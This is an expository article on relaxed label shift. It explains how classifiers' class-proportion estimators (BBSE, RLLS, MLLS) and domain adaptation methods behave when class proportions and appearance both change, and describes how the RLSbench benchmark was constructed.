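# Benchmarks of relaxed label shift: testing classifiers when class proportions and class appearance change together

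## Label shift, its relaxed form and the methods under test

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as X-ray images or website comments, into a fixed set of classes. Its makers fit it to labelled examples and then apply it to new, unlabelled inputs. In label shift, the class proportions differ between these two sets of data, but each class looks the same in both. In relaxed label shift, the proportions differ and the classes also look somewhat different. Researchers have well-understood corrections for label shift, but these are not guaranteed to work under relaxed label shift, which is closer to what happens when people use a classifier in a new place.

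Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and one in ten of its patients has the disease. A second hospital adopts the classifier in winter, when three in ten of its patients have pneumonia, and it uses another manufacturer's scanner. Published papers describe both kinds of change. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) described a pneumonia predictor that was trained on data with 0.1% positive cases and flagged 5% of patients the following January. They suspected that the real rate would be even higher, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare tends to label ambiguous images as healthy. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that networks had high accuracy on images from the sources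 used in training and poor accuracy on images from other sources. One reason they gave is that a network can pick up differences between X-ray machines.

### Three kinds of shift

The first hospital's labelled images are the source, and the second hospital's unlabelled images are the target. Each image $x$ has a class $y$. The class proportions are $p_s(y)$ in the source and $p_t(y)$ in the target, here 10% and 30% for pneumonia. The class-conditional distribution $p(x|y)$ is the distribution of images within one class, for example what pneumonia looks like on a hospital's X-rays.

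Label shift means that

$$p_s(y) \neq p_t(y), \qquad p_s(x|y) = p_t(x|y) \ \text{ for every class } y.$$

Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift. It suits problems in which the class causes the input. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak can triple the number of patients without changing how the disease affects the lungs.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$, but the probability of each class given a particular input does not, $p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x)$. This assumption and label shift can lead to different advice about whether to adjust a classifier. Lipton and colleagues imagined one that predicts pneumonia only from whether the patient coughs. A cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in ordinary months, so the classifier's probabilities become too low, but anyone who assumed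 covariate shift would leave them unchanged.

A new scanner fits neither label shift nor covariate shift well. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) treats a damaged sensor, or a camera under changed lighting, as covariate shift. It adds the condition that $p(x|y)$ changes too, because otherwise some cases would count as both label shift and covariate shift. But a scanner that makes every image a little brighter can also change what a given pattern of grey values means, and then $p(y|x)$, which covariate shift assumes is fixed, changes as well. Even disease prevalence, the textbook case of label shift, rarely changes alone. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed together with treatment protocols, the age of the infected population and the genetic makeup of the virus.

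That last example comes from Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, a large benchmark for exactly this mixture. They define relaxed label shift by letting $p_t(y)$ differ from $p_s(y)$ in any way at all, while requiring that

$$\max_y \ \mathcal{D}\big(p_s(x|y),\, p_t(x|y)\big) \le \epsilon$$

for some distance $\mathcal{D}$ between distributions and some small $\epsilon > 0$. The maximum runs over the classes, so the class whose appearance has changed most must still lie within $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0$ the definition collapses into label shift.

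$\epsilon$ is hard to measure. Comparing $p_s(x|y)$ with $p_t(x|y)$ requires target images sorted by class, and the target has no labels. Even with labels, it is hard to verify from finite samples that the distance is below a small $\epsilon$. The value also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$, for which Garg and colleagues suggest total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence or a Wasserstein distance that bounds how far any single point must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the new scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image, no target image is identical to any source image. Total variation then takes its largest possible value, even if the lungs look the same, while the Wasserstein distance stays small. One can instead measure the distance between features that matter for the diagnosis, but one has to identify those features first. Garg and colleagues do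 not measure $\epsilon$ in their experiments. They concede that they have no rigorous account of the sense in which popular benchmark datasets satisfy the condition, and they leave that to future work.

### Estimating the target's class proportions

Class-prior estimators infer the target class proportions, $p_t(y)$, from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled target data. They don't model the images, so they remain practical when each image has many thousands of pixels.

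The obvious method is to count. Suppose that, on held-out images from the first hospital, the classifier flags 70% of the patients with pneumonia (its true-positive rate, tpr) and 5% of those without it (its false-positive rate, fpr). At the second hospital, if the scanner changed nothing, it flags $0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 24.5\%$ of patients. The count is too low. It is easy to repair, though, because the same equation runs backwards:

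$$\hat p_t(\text{pneumonia}) = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{fpr}}{\text{tpr} - \text{fpr}} = \frac{0.245 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0.30.$$

Researchers in quantification, the field that treats estimating class proportions as a task in itself, call this adjusted classify and count. The method requires the tpr and fpr to be the same in the target as in the source, which an unchanged $p(x|y)$ guarantees. González and colleagues say this condition is hard to meet or verify in practice. If the new scanner raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%, the flagged share would also be 24.5%, even with prevalence unchanged at 10%.

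Black box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues introduced, extends the repair to any number of classes. (They learned after submission that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966.) Let $\hat C$ be the confusion matrix on held-out source data, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the share of examples that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier puts in class $i$. Let $\hat\mu$ list the shares of the predicted classes in the target. Under label shift $\mu = Cw$, where $w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ is the ratio of target to source proportions, and so

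$$\hat w = \hat C^{-1} \hat\mu, \qquad \hat p_t(y) = \hat w(y)\, p_s(y).$$

For the two hospitals,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.245 \\ 0.755 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.070 & 0.045 \\ 0.030 & 0.855 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w(\text{pneumonia}) \\ w(\text{healthy}) \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives the weights 3 and 0.778. BBSE requires label shift, at least some source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, and its probabilities need not be trustworthy, as long as its predictions separate the classes to some extent.

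Weak separation is costly all the same. In the two-class formula every sampling error in the flagged share gets divided by tpr − fpr. A gap of 0.65 enlarges it by about half, and a gap of 0.1 enlarges it tenfold. For the general case Lipton and colleagues proved that, with enough source data, the squared error of $\hat w$ is with high probability at most

$$\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right),$$

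where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of source and target examples, $k$ is the number of classes, $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and the method is useless. For a perfect classifier $\sigma_{\min}$ equals the source share of the rarest class, so a very rare class weakens the bound however good the classifier is. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, describes BBSE as the default baseline of the field and makes the same complaint about it. Each column of the matrix often rests on a few hundred examples at most, and the inversion can blow up small fluctuations.

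Regularised learning under label shifts (RLLS) trades some of that variance for bias. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, replaced the inversion with a penalised fit, which RLSbench uses in the form

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \ \big\|\hat C w - \hat\mu\big\|_2 + \lambda \,\|w - 1\|_2,$$

with the weights positive and the implied target proportions summing to one. The second term pulls every weight towards 1, the value that means "no shift". With little data the estimate therefore stays near the source proportions instead of swinging wildly. The original procedure adds another safeguard: below a certain number of target examples it ignores the estimated shift altogether. RLLS still needs label shift and a classifier that separates the classes.

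A different route uses the classifier's probabilities in place of its decisions. Write $f_y(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. Output averaging, or probabilistic classify and count, takes the mean over the $m$ target examples:

$$\hat p_t(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_y(x_i).$$

This is correct if $p(y|x)$ has not changed and the classifier is calibrated on the target, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies there, as under covariate shift with a good classifier. Under label shift, the average is too close to the source proportion. For example, suppose the hospital's classifier outputs 0.61 for a flagged image and 0.034 for any other, which are the true shares of pneumonia in the two groups at the first hospital. Its average output at the second hospital is then 17.5%, but the true share there is 30%.

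Maximum likelihood label shift estimation (MLLS) begins with that average and keeps going. It looks for the weights under which the observed target data are most probable,

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w} \ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sum_{y} w(y)\, f_y(x_i),$$

under the same constraints on $w$ as before. The usual algorithm is expectation maximisation, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to the problem in 2002. The quantification literature calls the method SLD after them. Starting from $q^{(0)} = p_s$, it alternates two steps:

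$$q^{(s)}(y|x_i) = \frac{\frac{q^{(s)}(y)}{p_s(y)} f_y(x_i)}{\sum_j \frac{q^{(s)}(j)}{p_s(j)} f_j(x_i)}, \qquad q^{(s+1)}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q^{(s)}(y|x_i).$$

The first step corrects each patient's probabilities using the current guess at the prevalence, and the second averages the corrected probabilities to get a new guess. With the two-valued classifier, the guesses are 17.5%, 23.1%, 26.3%, 28.1% and so on, approaching 30%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one.

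MLLS and BBSE agree in this example because the two output values carry no more information than the flag does. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed that, more generally, BBSE is roughly MLLS with a very coarse calibration. Finer probabilities give MLLS more information, since it can then treat an image at 0.95 differently from one at 0.55. In their experiments on synthetic data and two standard image sets, the mean squared error of MLLS was two to ten times lower than that of BBSE, depending on the size of the shift.

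Garg and colleagues proved that MLLS converges to the right answer when, in addition to label shift, the confusion matrix is invertible and the classifier is calibrated on the source for all classes jointly. Neural networks seldom meet the calibration condition as trained, and MLLS does worse than BBSE when it uses their uncalibrated outputs. Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrated the network on held-out source data first. Temperature scaling, the common method, divides all the network's raw scores by one number, but it left systematic errors in the average probability of each class. Adding one correction term per class removed most of these errors, and with this change MLLS beat both BBSE and RLLS across several image datasets. However, those datasets had true label shift by construction, and a network calibrated on source images may not stay calibrated when the appearance of the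 images changes, for example with a different scanner.

### Reweighting the classifier

Once somebody has an estimate of the target proportions, updating the classifier takes one line. By Bayes' rule $p_t(y|x)$ is proportional to $p_t(x|y)\,p_t(y)$, and under label shift the first factor equals $p_s(x|y)$, which is itself proportional to $p_s(y|x)/p_s(y)$. Each class probability therefore gets multiplied by the ratio of target to source proportions, and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

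$$f'_y(x) = \frac{\hat w(y)\, f_y(x)}{\sum_j \hat w(j)\, f_j(x)}, \qquad \hat w(y) = \frac{\hat p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}.$$

Take a patient to whom a classifier with finer outputs gives a 0.40 probability of pneumonia. At the first hospital that is a "healthy" verdict. At the second, the weights are $0.30/0.10 = 3$ for pneumonia and $0.70/0.90 = 0.778$ for healthy, so

$$f' = \frac{3 \times 0.40}{3 \times 0.40 + 0.778 \times 0.60} = 0.72,$$

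and the verdict flips. With two classes, reweighting amounts to moving the threshold: every patient whose original probability exceeds about 0.21 now counts as a pneumonia case. If the original probabilities were exact and only the prevalence has changed, no other rule has higher expected accuracy at the second hospital. If the classifier's makers balanced the source data before training, $p_s(y)$ is the same for every class and the formula reduces to multiplying by $\hat p_t(y)$.

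Lipton et al. and Azizzadenesheli et al. instead used the weights to retrain the classifier on the source data, with each example counting in proportion to the weight of its class. Retraining takes more computation, and this kind of weighting has worked less well than expected for deep networks, which is one reason Alexandari et al. preferred to correct the outputs.

### Adaptation methods and the two yardsticks

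Reweighting deals with class proportions and leaves the new scanner alone. For changes in appearance, researchers turn to domain adaptation, which uses the unlabelled target images to fit the model to the target. Garg and colleagues, in RLSbench, sort the methods into three families:

- Domain alignment methods, such as DANN and its conditional version CDANN, train the network to represent source and target images so similarly that the two sets become hard to tell apart.
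- Self-training methods, such as FixMatch and Noisy Student, let the classifier label the target examples itself and then train on those guesses as if they were true labels.
- Test-time adaptation starts from a finished source model and adjusts only a few parameters or statistics on the target data. BN-adapt, which recomputes the averages in a network's normalisation layers, and TENT, which makes predictions more confident, belong here.

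The baseline for all of them is the source-only classifier, which is trained without target data. They can be combined with any of the prior estimators, because BBSE, RLLS, MLLS and output averaging can use the outputs of either an adapted classifier or the original.

The first of two measures for comparing results is accuracy on the target, the share of held-out target examples that the classifier labels correctly. The experimenters know the true labels of these examples and keep them out of training. Accuracies on different targets are not directly comparable, because a rule that calls everybody healthy scores 90% at the first hospital and 70% at the second. The difference from the source-only classifier's accuracy on the same target is more informative.

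The second measure is the $\ell_1$ error of the estimated class proportions,

$$\sum_y \big|\hat p_t(y) - p_t(y)\big|,$$

which runs from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for one that puts everything in classes that do not occur. At the second hospital the raw count of flagged patients has an error of $|0.245 - 0.30| + |0.755 - 0.70| = 0.11$. Output averaging with the two-valued classifier has an error of 0.25, and assuming that nothing has changed gives 0.40. A small $\ell_1$ error does not ensure high accuracy, because the reweighted classifier still has to recognise pneumonia on the new scanner's images.

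## What theory predicts when both class proportions and class appearance change

When a new scanner changes how pneumonia looks, it also changes the classifier's error rates. BBSE and its two-class form, adjusted classify and count, assume those rates are fixed, so their estimates of the class proportions will be off. With two classes, one line of algebra gives the size of this error.

### The error of a corrected count

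Let $t$ be the classifier's true-positive rate on the source and $f$ its false-positive rate. At the second hospital the rates are $t'$ and $f'$, and a share $p$ of the patients has pneumonia, so the classifier flags $t'p + f'(1-p)$ of them. The correction still subtracts the old $f$ and divides by the old $t - f$. Hence

$$\hat p - p = \frac{t'p + f'(1-p) - f}{t-f} - p = \frac{(t'-t)\,p + (f'-f)(1-p)}{t-f}.$$

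The number of target images does not appear in this formula, so collecting more of them does not reduce the error. When the disease is rare, the false-positive rate matters most. At a prevalence of 10%, a one-point change in $f'$ moves the estimate nine times as far as a one-point change in $t'$. A classifier that separates the classes poorly has a small $t - f$, which enlarges both this error and sampling noise.

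Suppose $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, and the new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, so $f'$ rises to 0.2 while $t'$ stays at 0.9. If 10% of the patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 27\%$ of them. The corrected estimate is $(0.27 - 0.1)/0.8 \approx 21\%$, which is about twice the true 10% but closer than the raw 27%.

Suppose instead that the new scanner makes pneumonia fainter. Both rates fall, to $t' = 0.7$ and $f' = 0.05$, and 30% of the patients are ill. The classifier flags $0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 24.5\%$, and the correction turns this into $(0.245 - 0.1)/0.8 \approx 18\%$. The correction made the estimate worse, from 5.5 points too low to about 12 points too low. The same formula with the new rates would have returned exactly 30%.

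With these source rates, the correction always moves the flagged share $r$ away from one half: $\hat p = r + 0.25\,(r - 0.5)$. Under label shift this is appropriate, because the classifier's usual mistakes pull the share towards one half. In the second case, the fainter images had already pulled the share below the true proportion, so the correction made the estimate worse by lowering it further.

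The effects of changes in $t'$ and $f'$ can also cancel. If $t'$ falls by 0.1 and $f'$ rises by 0.1, the error is $(1-2p)/8$, which is zero at a prevalence of 50% and 10 percentage points at a prevalence of 10%. With more than two classes, the error in the BBSE weights is, by the same algebra, $C^{-1}(C' - C)\,w$, where $C'$ is the confusion matrix with the target's error rates and the source's class proportions.

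### From a wrong estimate to wrong decisions

Suppose the classifier's makers balanced the source data, so that half of the images show pneumonia, and the classifier's outputs are calibrated on that data. The reweighted classifier then predicts pneumonia for an output $s$ when $s\,\hat p > (1-s)(1-\hat p)$, which simplifies to $s > 1 - \hat p$. In the second case, the right cutoff is 0.70, but the estimate of 18% raises it to 0.82. A patient with an output of 0.75 has a 56% chance of pneumonia, but the reweighted classifier estimates 40% and classifies the patient as healthy.

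A poor estimate can still be better than none. Without reweighting, the cutoff would stay at 0.50, and the classifier would wrongly flag the patients between 0.50 and 0.70. Whether that lowers accuracy more than missing those between 0.70 and 0.82 depends on how many patients fall into each band. Reweighting is more dangerous when the disease is rare and the false-positive rate falls. With a prevalence of 5%, $t' = 0.9$ and $f' = 0.05$, the estimate is slightly negative. If the software sets it to zero, reweighting multiplies every pneumonia probability by zero and the classifier never flags anyone.

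The cutoff of 0.70 is right only if, for each image, the ratio $p(x|\text{pneumonia})/p(x|\text{healthy})$ is the same at both hospitals. A new scanner can change this ratio, and then even a perfect estimate of the prevalence leads to the wrong cutoff.

### When the probability of disease given the image stays fixed

Under covariate shift, $p(y|x)$ is the same in source and target, but the classifier's error rates generally change with the mix of images, so confusion-matrix inversion is the wrong tool. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, showed why an alternative also fails. It multiplies the share of target images that are flagged by the proportion of flagged source patients who were ill, does the same for unflagged images, and adds the two results. Suppose half of the flagged source images have a 60% probability of pneumonia and the other half 95%, so that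 about 78% of flagged source patients are ill. If all the flagged images at the second hospital are like those in the 95% half, then 95% of flagged patients there are ill, although $p(y|x)$ has not changed for any image.

If $p(x|y)$ stays the same, so does the distribution within each class of anything computed from $x$, including a yes-or-no flag. Label shift therefore survives when the data are reduced to flags, and BBSE can work from the flags alone. Tasche proved that covariate shift survives such a reduction, for every target that the source covers, only if the reduced data give the same class probability as the full data. A flag almost never meets this condition because it has two values and so can give only two probabilities.

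Output averaging remains valid, but it needs good probabilities for the images that are common in the target, and the source may contain few such images. Tasche also proposed training many classifiers with different penalties for the two kinds of mistake and averaging their counts, but nobody had tested this idea thoroughly at the time.

### Factorizable joint shift

Label shift and covariate shift are the two extremes of a wider assumption, factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues proposed in 2022. It requires that

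$$\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)} = a(x)\,b(y)$$

for some functions $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is constant, this is label shift, and if $b$ is constant, it is covariate shift. The general case amounts to one after the other. For example, an outbreak changes the class proportions, and the hospital then discards images that fail a quality check. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, extended the theory from classes to numerical labels and examined what unlabelled target data can reveal under this assumption.

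The target inputs alone provide little information about the shift. Suppose the classifier with $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$ and a balanced source flags 27% of the target. Label shift implies a prevalence of 21%, while covariate shift, applied to the flags, implies $0.27 \times 0.9 + 0.73 \times 0.1 = 32\%$. Both fit the flagged share exactly, but the true prevalence in the worked case with cloudier lungs was 10%. Varying $b$ and choosing $a$ to match can produce any prevalence strictly between 0 and 1. Tasche notes that the target inputs do not determine the shift without an added constraint.

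The assumption also separates two quantities that are equal under label shift. The correct class probabilities in the target are

$$p_t(y|x) = \frac{b(y)\,p_s(y|x)}{\sum_j b(j)\,p_s(j|x)}.$$

This has the same form as reweighting, but the weight $b(y)$ need not be proportional to $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. If the quality check rejects more images of ill patients than of healthy ones, it lowers the prevalence of illness in the remaining data without changing $p(y|x)$. A reweighted classifier would wrongly adjust for that drop.

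Tasche studies the constraint that $a(x)$ averages to 1 over the source images of each class. To satisfy it, the quality check would have to remove the same share of every class. Under this constraint, $b(y)$ equals the ratio of class proportions, and the true proportions are a fixed point of the expectation-maximisation algorithm behind MLLS. MLLS can therefore give the right answer even though $p(x|y)$ has changed. But nobody can verify the constraint without target labels, because it applies to each class separately.

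If no mixture of the source classes reproduces the distribution of target inputs, the label shift assumption is false, but a perfect fit does not prove it true. In one of Tasche's examples, with a numerical label and a single two-valued input, the algorithm matched the target inputs almost exactly from each of three starting points but gave three clearly different label distributions.

The theory also requires that every kind of target input can occur in the source. The scanner that prints a mark on every image violates this requirement.

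### Small departures from label shift

Another approach is to ask how much a small change in $p(x|y)$ can harm an estimator designed for label shift. Lecestre (2026) answered this for maximum likelihood in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*. He analysed ρ-estimators, a family of robust estimators that Baraud, Birgé and Sart introduced in 2016, and showed that the maximum likelihood estimate is a ρ-estimator whenever it exists. His guarantees therefore apply to MLLS as people already use it.

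In the simplest version, the estimator works directly with the class-conditional distributions. If one uses those of the source in a target where they have changed, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\xi}$

$$C\,\|\hat p_t - p_t\|_1^2 \;\le\; \max_y h^2\big(p_s(x|y),\,p_t(x|y)\big) + \frac{k\log(m/k) + \xi}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of target examples and $k$ the number of classes. $h$ is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The constant $C$ is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart. The first term on the right has the same form as the definition of relaxed label shift, with the squared Hellinger distance in the role of $\mathcal{D}$. The second term shrinks with more data and the first does not.

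This guarantee is useful only for very small changes. With the constants in Lecestre's proof, even if the classes do not overlap, the squared Hellinger distance must be below about 0.0006 for the bound on the $\ell_1$ error to fall below 2, the largest possible error. Two bell curves of equal width differ by that much when their means are 0.07 standard deviations apart. The constants are probably far from the best possible, so the result is a better guide to how the error grows than to its size.

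Lecestre also covers contamination, in which a share $\lambda$ of the target comes from an unrelated distribution. The squared-error bound then grows by an amount proportional to $\lambda$, whatever the contaminating images look like. This increase is negligible when $\lambda$ is small compared with $k\log(m/k)/m$, which is about 0.0017, or 17 images, for $k=2$ classes and $m=10{,}000$ images. Contamination is a good model of a few misfiled scans, but a poor model of a new scanner, which changes every image.

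For estimators that start from a classifier, the bound includes a term that multiplies the average gap on the source between the classifier's probabilities and the exact ones by the largest ratio of target to source proportions. A large shift in proportions therefore makes the bound more sensitive to classifier errors. Under exact label shift, the joint calibration that MLLS already requires removes this term. Lecestre found that calibrating each class separately does not seem to be enough.

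### Why matching the features can fail

Domain alignment methods such as DANN try to give a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image, the same distribution in source and target. When class proportions differ between the two, matching the distributions causes errors.

Suppose the features have the same distribution in the source and the target, but 50% of the source and only 10% of the target is positive. Any classifier that uses these features then labels the same share $q$ positive in both. The gap between $q$ and the true share of positives cannot exceed the error rate, so the source error is at least $|q - 0.5|$ and the target error is at least $|q - 0.1|$. These errors sum to at least 0.4 for any $q$. A classifier with no source errors therefore misclassifies at least 40% of the target, whereas labeling every example negative misclassifies only 10%. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues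 (2019) proved the case with zero source error in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_t \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(p_s(y), p_t(y)\big) - d_{JS}\big(p_s(z), p_t(z)\big)\Big)^2.$$

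Here $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are the source and target errors, $z$ stands for the features, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound holds when the class proportions are at least as far apart as the features. If a class's share changes from 50% to 10% and the features are perfectly aligned, the bound is only about 0.07, much less than the 0.4 from counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

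They illustrate this with an example in which the class proportions do not change. The source points lie between −1 and 0, with the positives in the right half, and the target points lie between 1 and 2, with the positives in the left half. A classifier that labels every point between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is correct on both. Sliding the source right by 1 and the target left by 1 makes the two sets coincide, but it puts the positives of each on the negatives of the other. Any classifier's errors on the two sets then sum to 1, although the bound gives zero. Equal class proportions are therefore not enough to make alignment safe.

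Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three sets of digit images with different class proportions. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) made the related criticism that requiring identical features is too strict when source and target already overlap. They gave examples in which source-only training did better.

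One remedy is to match the features class by class and leave the proportions free. Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, called this condition generalized label shift, and importance-weighted alignment methods pursue it by weighting the source classes before they align. Wu and colleagues instead loosened the alignment itself. They required only that

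$$\frac{p_t(z)}{p_s(z)} \le 1 + \beta \quad \text{for all features } z,$$

so that the target features must lie where source features are reasonably common but need not have the same distribution. If positives fall from 50% to 10%, negatives rise from 50% to 90%, and a perfect classifier needs $\beta$ to be at least $0.9/0.5 - 1 = 0.8$. Somebody who does not know the target proportions cannot work out this number, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the guarantee.

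The guarantee also needs an assumption beyond loose alignment, because features can satisfy the inequality and still swap the classes. Wu and colleagues assumed that a chain of small steps connects nearly every target example to a source example of the same class, without leaving that class in the target. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones. Checking this assumption requires target labels.

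Wu and colleagues trained on MNIST, a balanced set of handwritten digits, and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, sometimes keeping only half of the digits in the target. The relaxed method in the table is the version that reweights source examples, with $\beta = 4$.

| Accuracy on USPS (%) | Only digits 0–4 | Only digits 5–9 | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 74.3 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
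| DANN | 50.0 | 28.2 | 78.5 |
| Relaxed alignment | 81.0 | 60.8 | 82.0 |

From MNIST to USPS, DANN improved accuracy when the class proportions stayed the same and reduced it sharply when they changed. From USPS to MNIST, however, it beat the source-only classifier on the digits 5–9, by 37.1% to 30.3%. The relaxed method's accuracy depended on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the smallest value that the theory allows for this shift, its accuracy on the digits 5–9 of USPS was 49.1%, ten points below the source-only classifier.

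### What experiments have to measure

The error formula depends on $t' - t$ and $f' - f$, and measuring either difference requires labelled target images. Theory does not predict whether a real change of scanner, writing style or population will raise both rates, lower both or move them in opposite directions, or how large the changes will be.

Adapting the classifier changes all four rates. In the example with cloudier lungs, if adaptation reduced the difference between the two hospitals' false-positive rates from 0.10 to 0.02 and changed nothing else, the error of the corrected estimate would fall from 11 points to about 2. An adapted classifier that confused the classes could instead make the error larger. Experimenters can check which happens by hiding the target labels during adaptation and using them afterwards to measure the errors.

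## How RLSbench was built

Garg and colleagues built RLSbench from 14 existing datasets in which the classes look different from one part of the data to another, and then varied the class proportions. Earlier papers had each used different datasets, baselines and evaluation rules, which made it hard to tell which methods worked best.

RLSbench uses one part of each dataset as the source and several parts as targets, for a total of 56 source–target pairs. Each target has five levels of shift severity, with two random seeds per level, which makes $56 \times 5 \times 2 = 560$ shifts. The mildest level leaves the target's class proportions unchanged, so both seeds give the same proportions and only 504 combinations are distinct. An earlier version, which Garg and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2022, had 11 image datasets and a little over 200 shifts.

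Garg and colleagues tested 13 methods on these shifts and trained more than 30,000 models. They needed so many because most adaptation methods require a new training run for every shift. One source-only classifier can be used for all targets of a dataset, but DANN and FixMatch must be retrained whenever the target or its class proportions change.

### The datasets

Eleven of the 14 datasets contain images. CivilComments contains website comments, which the classifier sorts into toxic and harmless. The other two datasets are tabular. In MIMIC Readmission, the classifier uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, and in Retiring Adults, it uses US census records to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold.

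| What changes | Datasets | Source and targets | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Camelyon | Tissue images from three hospitals; images from two others | 3 |
| Year and region | FMoW | Satellite images from earlier years; images from two later periods | 3 |
| Year | MIMIC Readmission, Retiring Adults | Records from an early year; records from later years | 10 |
| Drawing style or medium | DomainNet, OfficeHome, VisDA | Photographs, product pictures or computer renderings; paintings, sketches, clip art or real photographs | 11 |
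| Image corruption or new collection | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Clean small photographs; versions with effects such as frost or fog, and a newly collected set for CIFAR-10 | 10 |
| Subpopulation | Entity13, Entity30, Living17, Nonliving26 | Some subtypes of each class; other subtypes, and newly collected images | 16 |
| Articles commented on | CivilComments | Comments on one group of articles; comments on two other groups | 3 |

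The counts include a held-out part of the source, which serves as an additional target in every dataset except Retiring Adults.

The four subpopulation datasets group the narrow classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broad ones. The class "dog", for example, can contain some breeds in the source and different breeds in the target. Networks for these four datasets start from random weights, because networks pretrained on ImageNet, which are used for most of the other image datasets, would already have been trained on the target's subtypes.

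The changes in appearance vary greatly in size. In VisDA, a classifier is trained on computer renderings and tested on real photographs, while all the comments in CivilComments come from the same website. Garg and colleagues did not measure $\epsilon$, so these changes cannot be ranked on a common scale, and only the change in class proportions has a numerical setting.

### Drawing the class proportions

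Most of the original datasets were designed to test changes in appearance, and their class proportions may hardly change. The project's poster, *rlsbench poster*, gives FMoW as an example of a dataset whose own shift in proportions is small. Garg and colleagues therefore created larger shifts by drawing new target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of positive numbers that sum to one. If $p_0(y)$ is the original share of class $y$ in the target, the new proportions are

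$$p_t \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\beta), \qquad \beta_y = \alpha\, p_0(y).$$

The levels of $\alpha$ are 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, and a fifth level, "None", keeps $p_t = p_0$. Under this formula the share of class $y$ has

$$\text{mean } p_0(y) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{\frac{p_0(y)\,\big(1-p_0(y)\big)}{\alpha+1}}.$$

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the further the draws tend to fall from the target's original proportions. The draws are centred on those proportions, not the source's. For example, if 10% of the source patients and 30% of the original target patients have pneumonia, the simulated prevalences average 30%. So even at the level "None", where RLSbench adds no shift, the source and target proportions may already differ.

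In a balanced two-class task, the standard deviation of one class's share is about 0.15 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.41 at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, one class makes up more than 95% of the target in about half of the draws, which is a much larger change than going from one pneumonia patient in ten to three in ten.

The same $\alpha$ would mean something else if the software multiplied it by the number of classes before drawing. The function that draws the proportions takes a finished list of parameters, one per class, and does not rescale it. Any multiplication would have to happen earlier, when the program prepares the list. For a balanced target, multiplying would give every class the parameter $\alpha$ itself, which is a common way to define a Dirichlet shift. With two classes the difference is moderate:

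| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation, printed formula | Standard deviation, $\alpha$ multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

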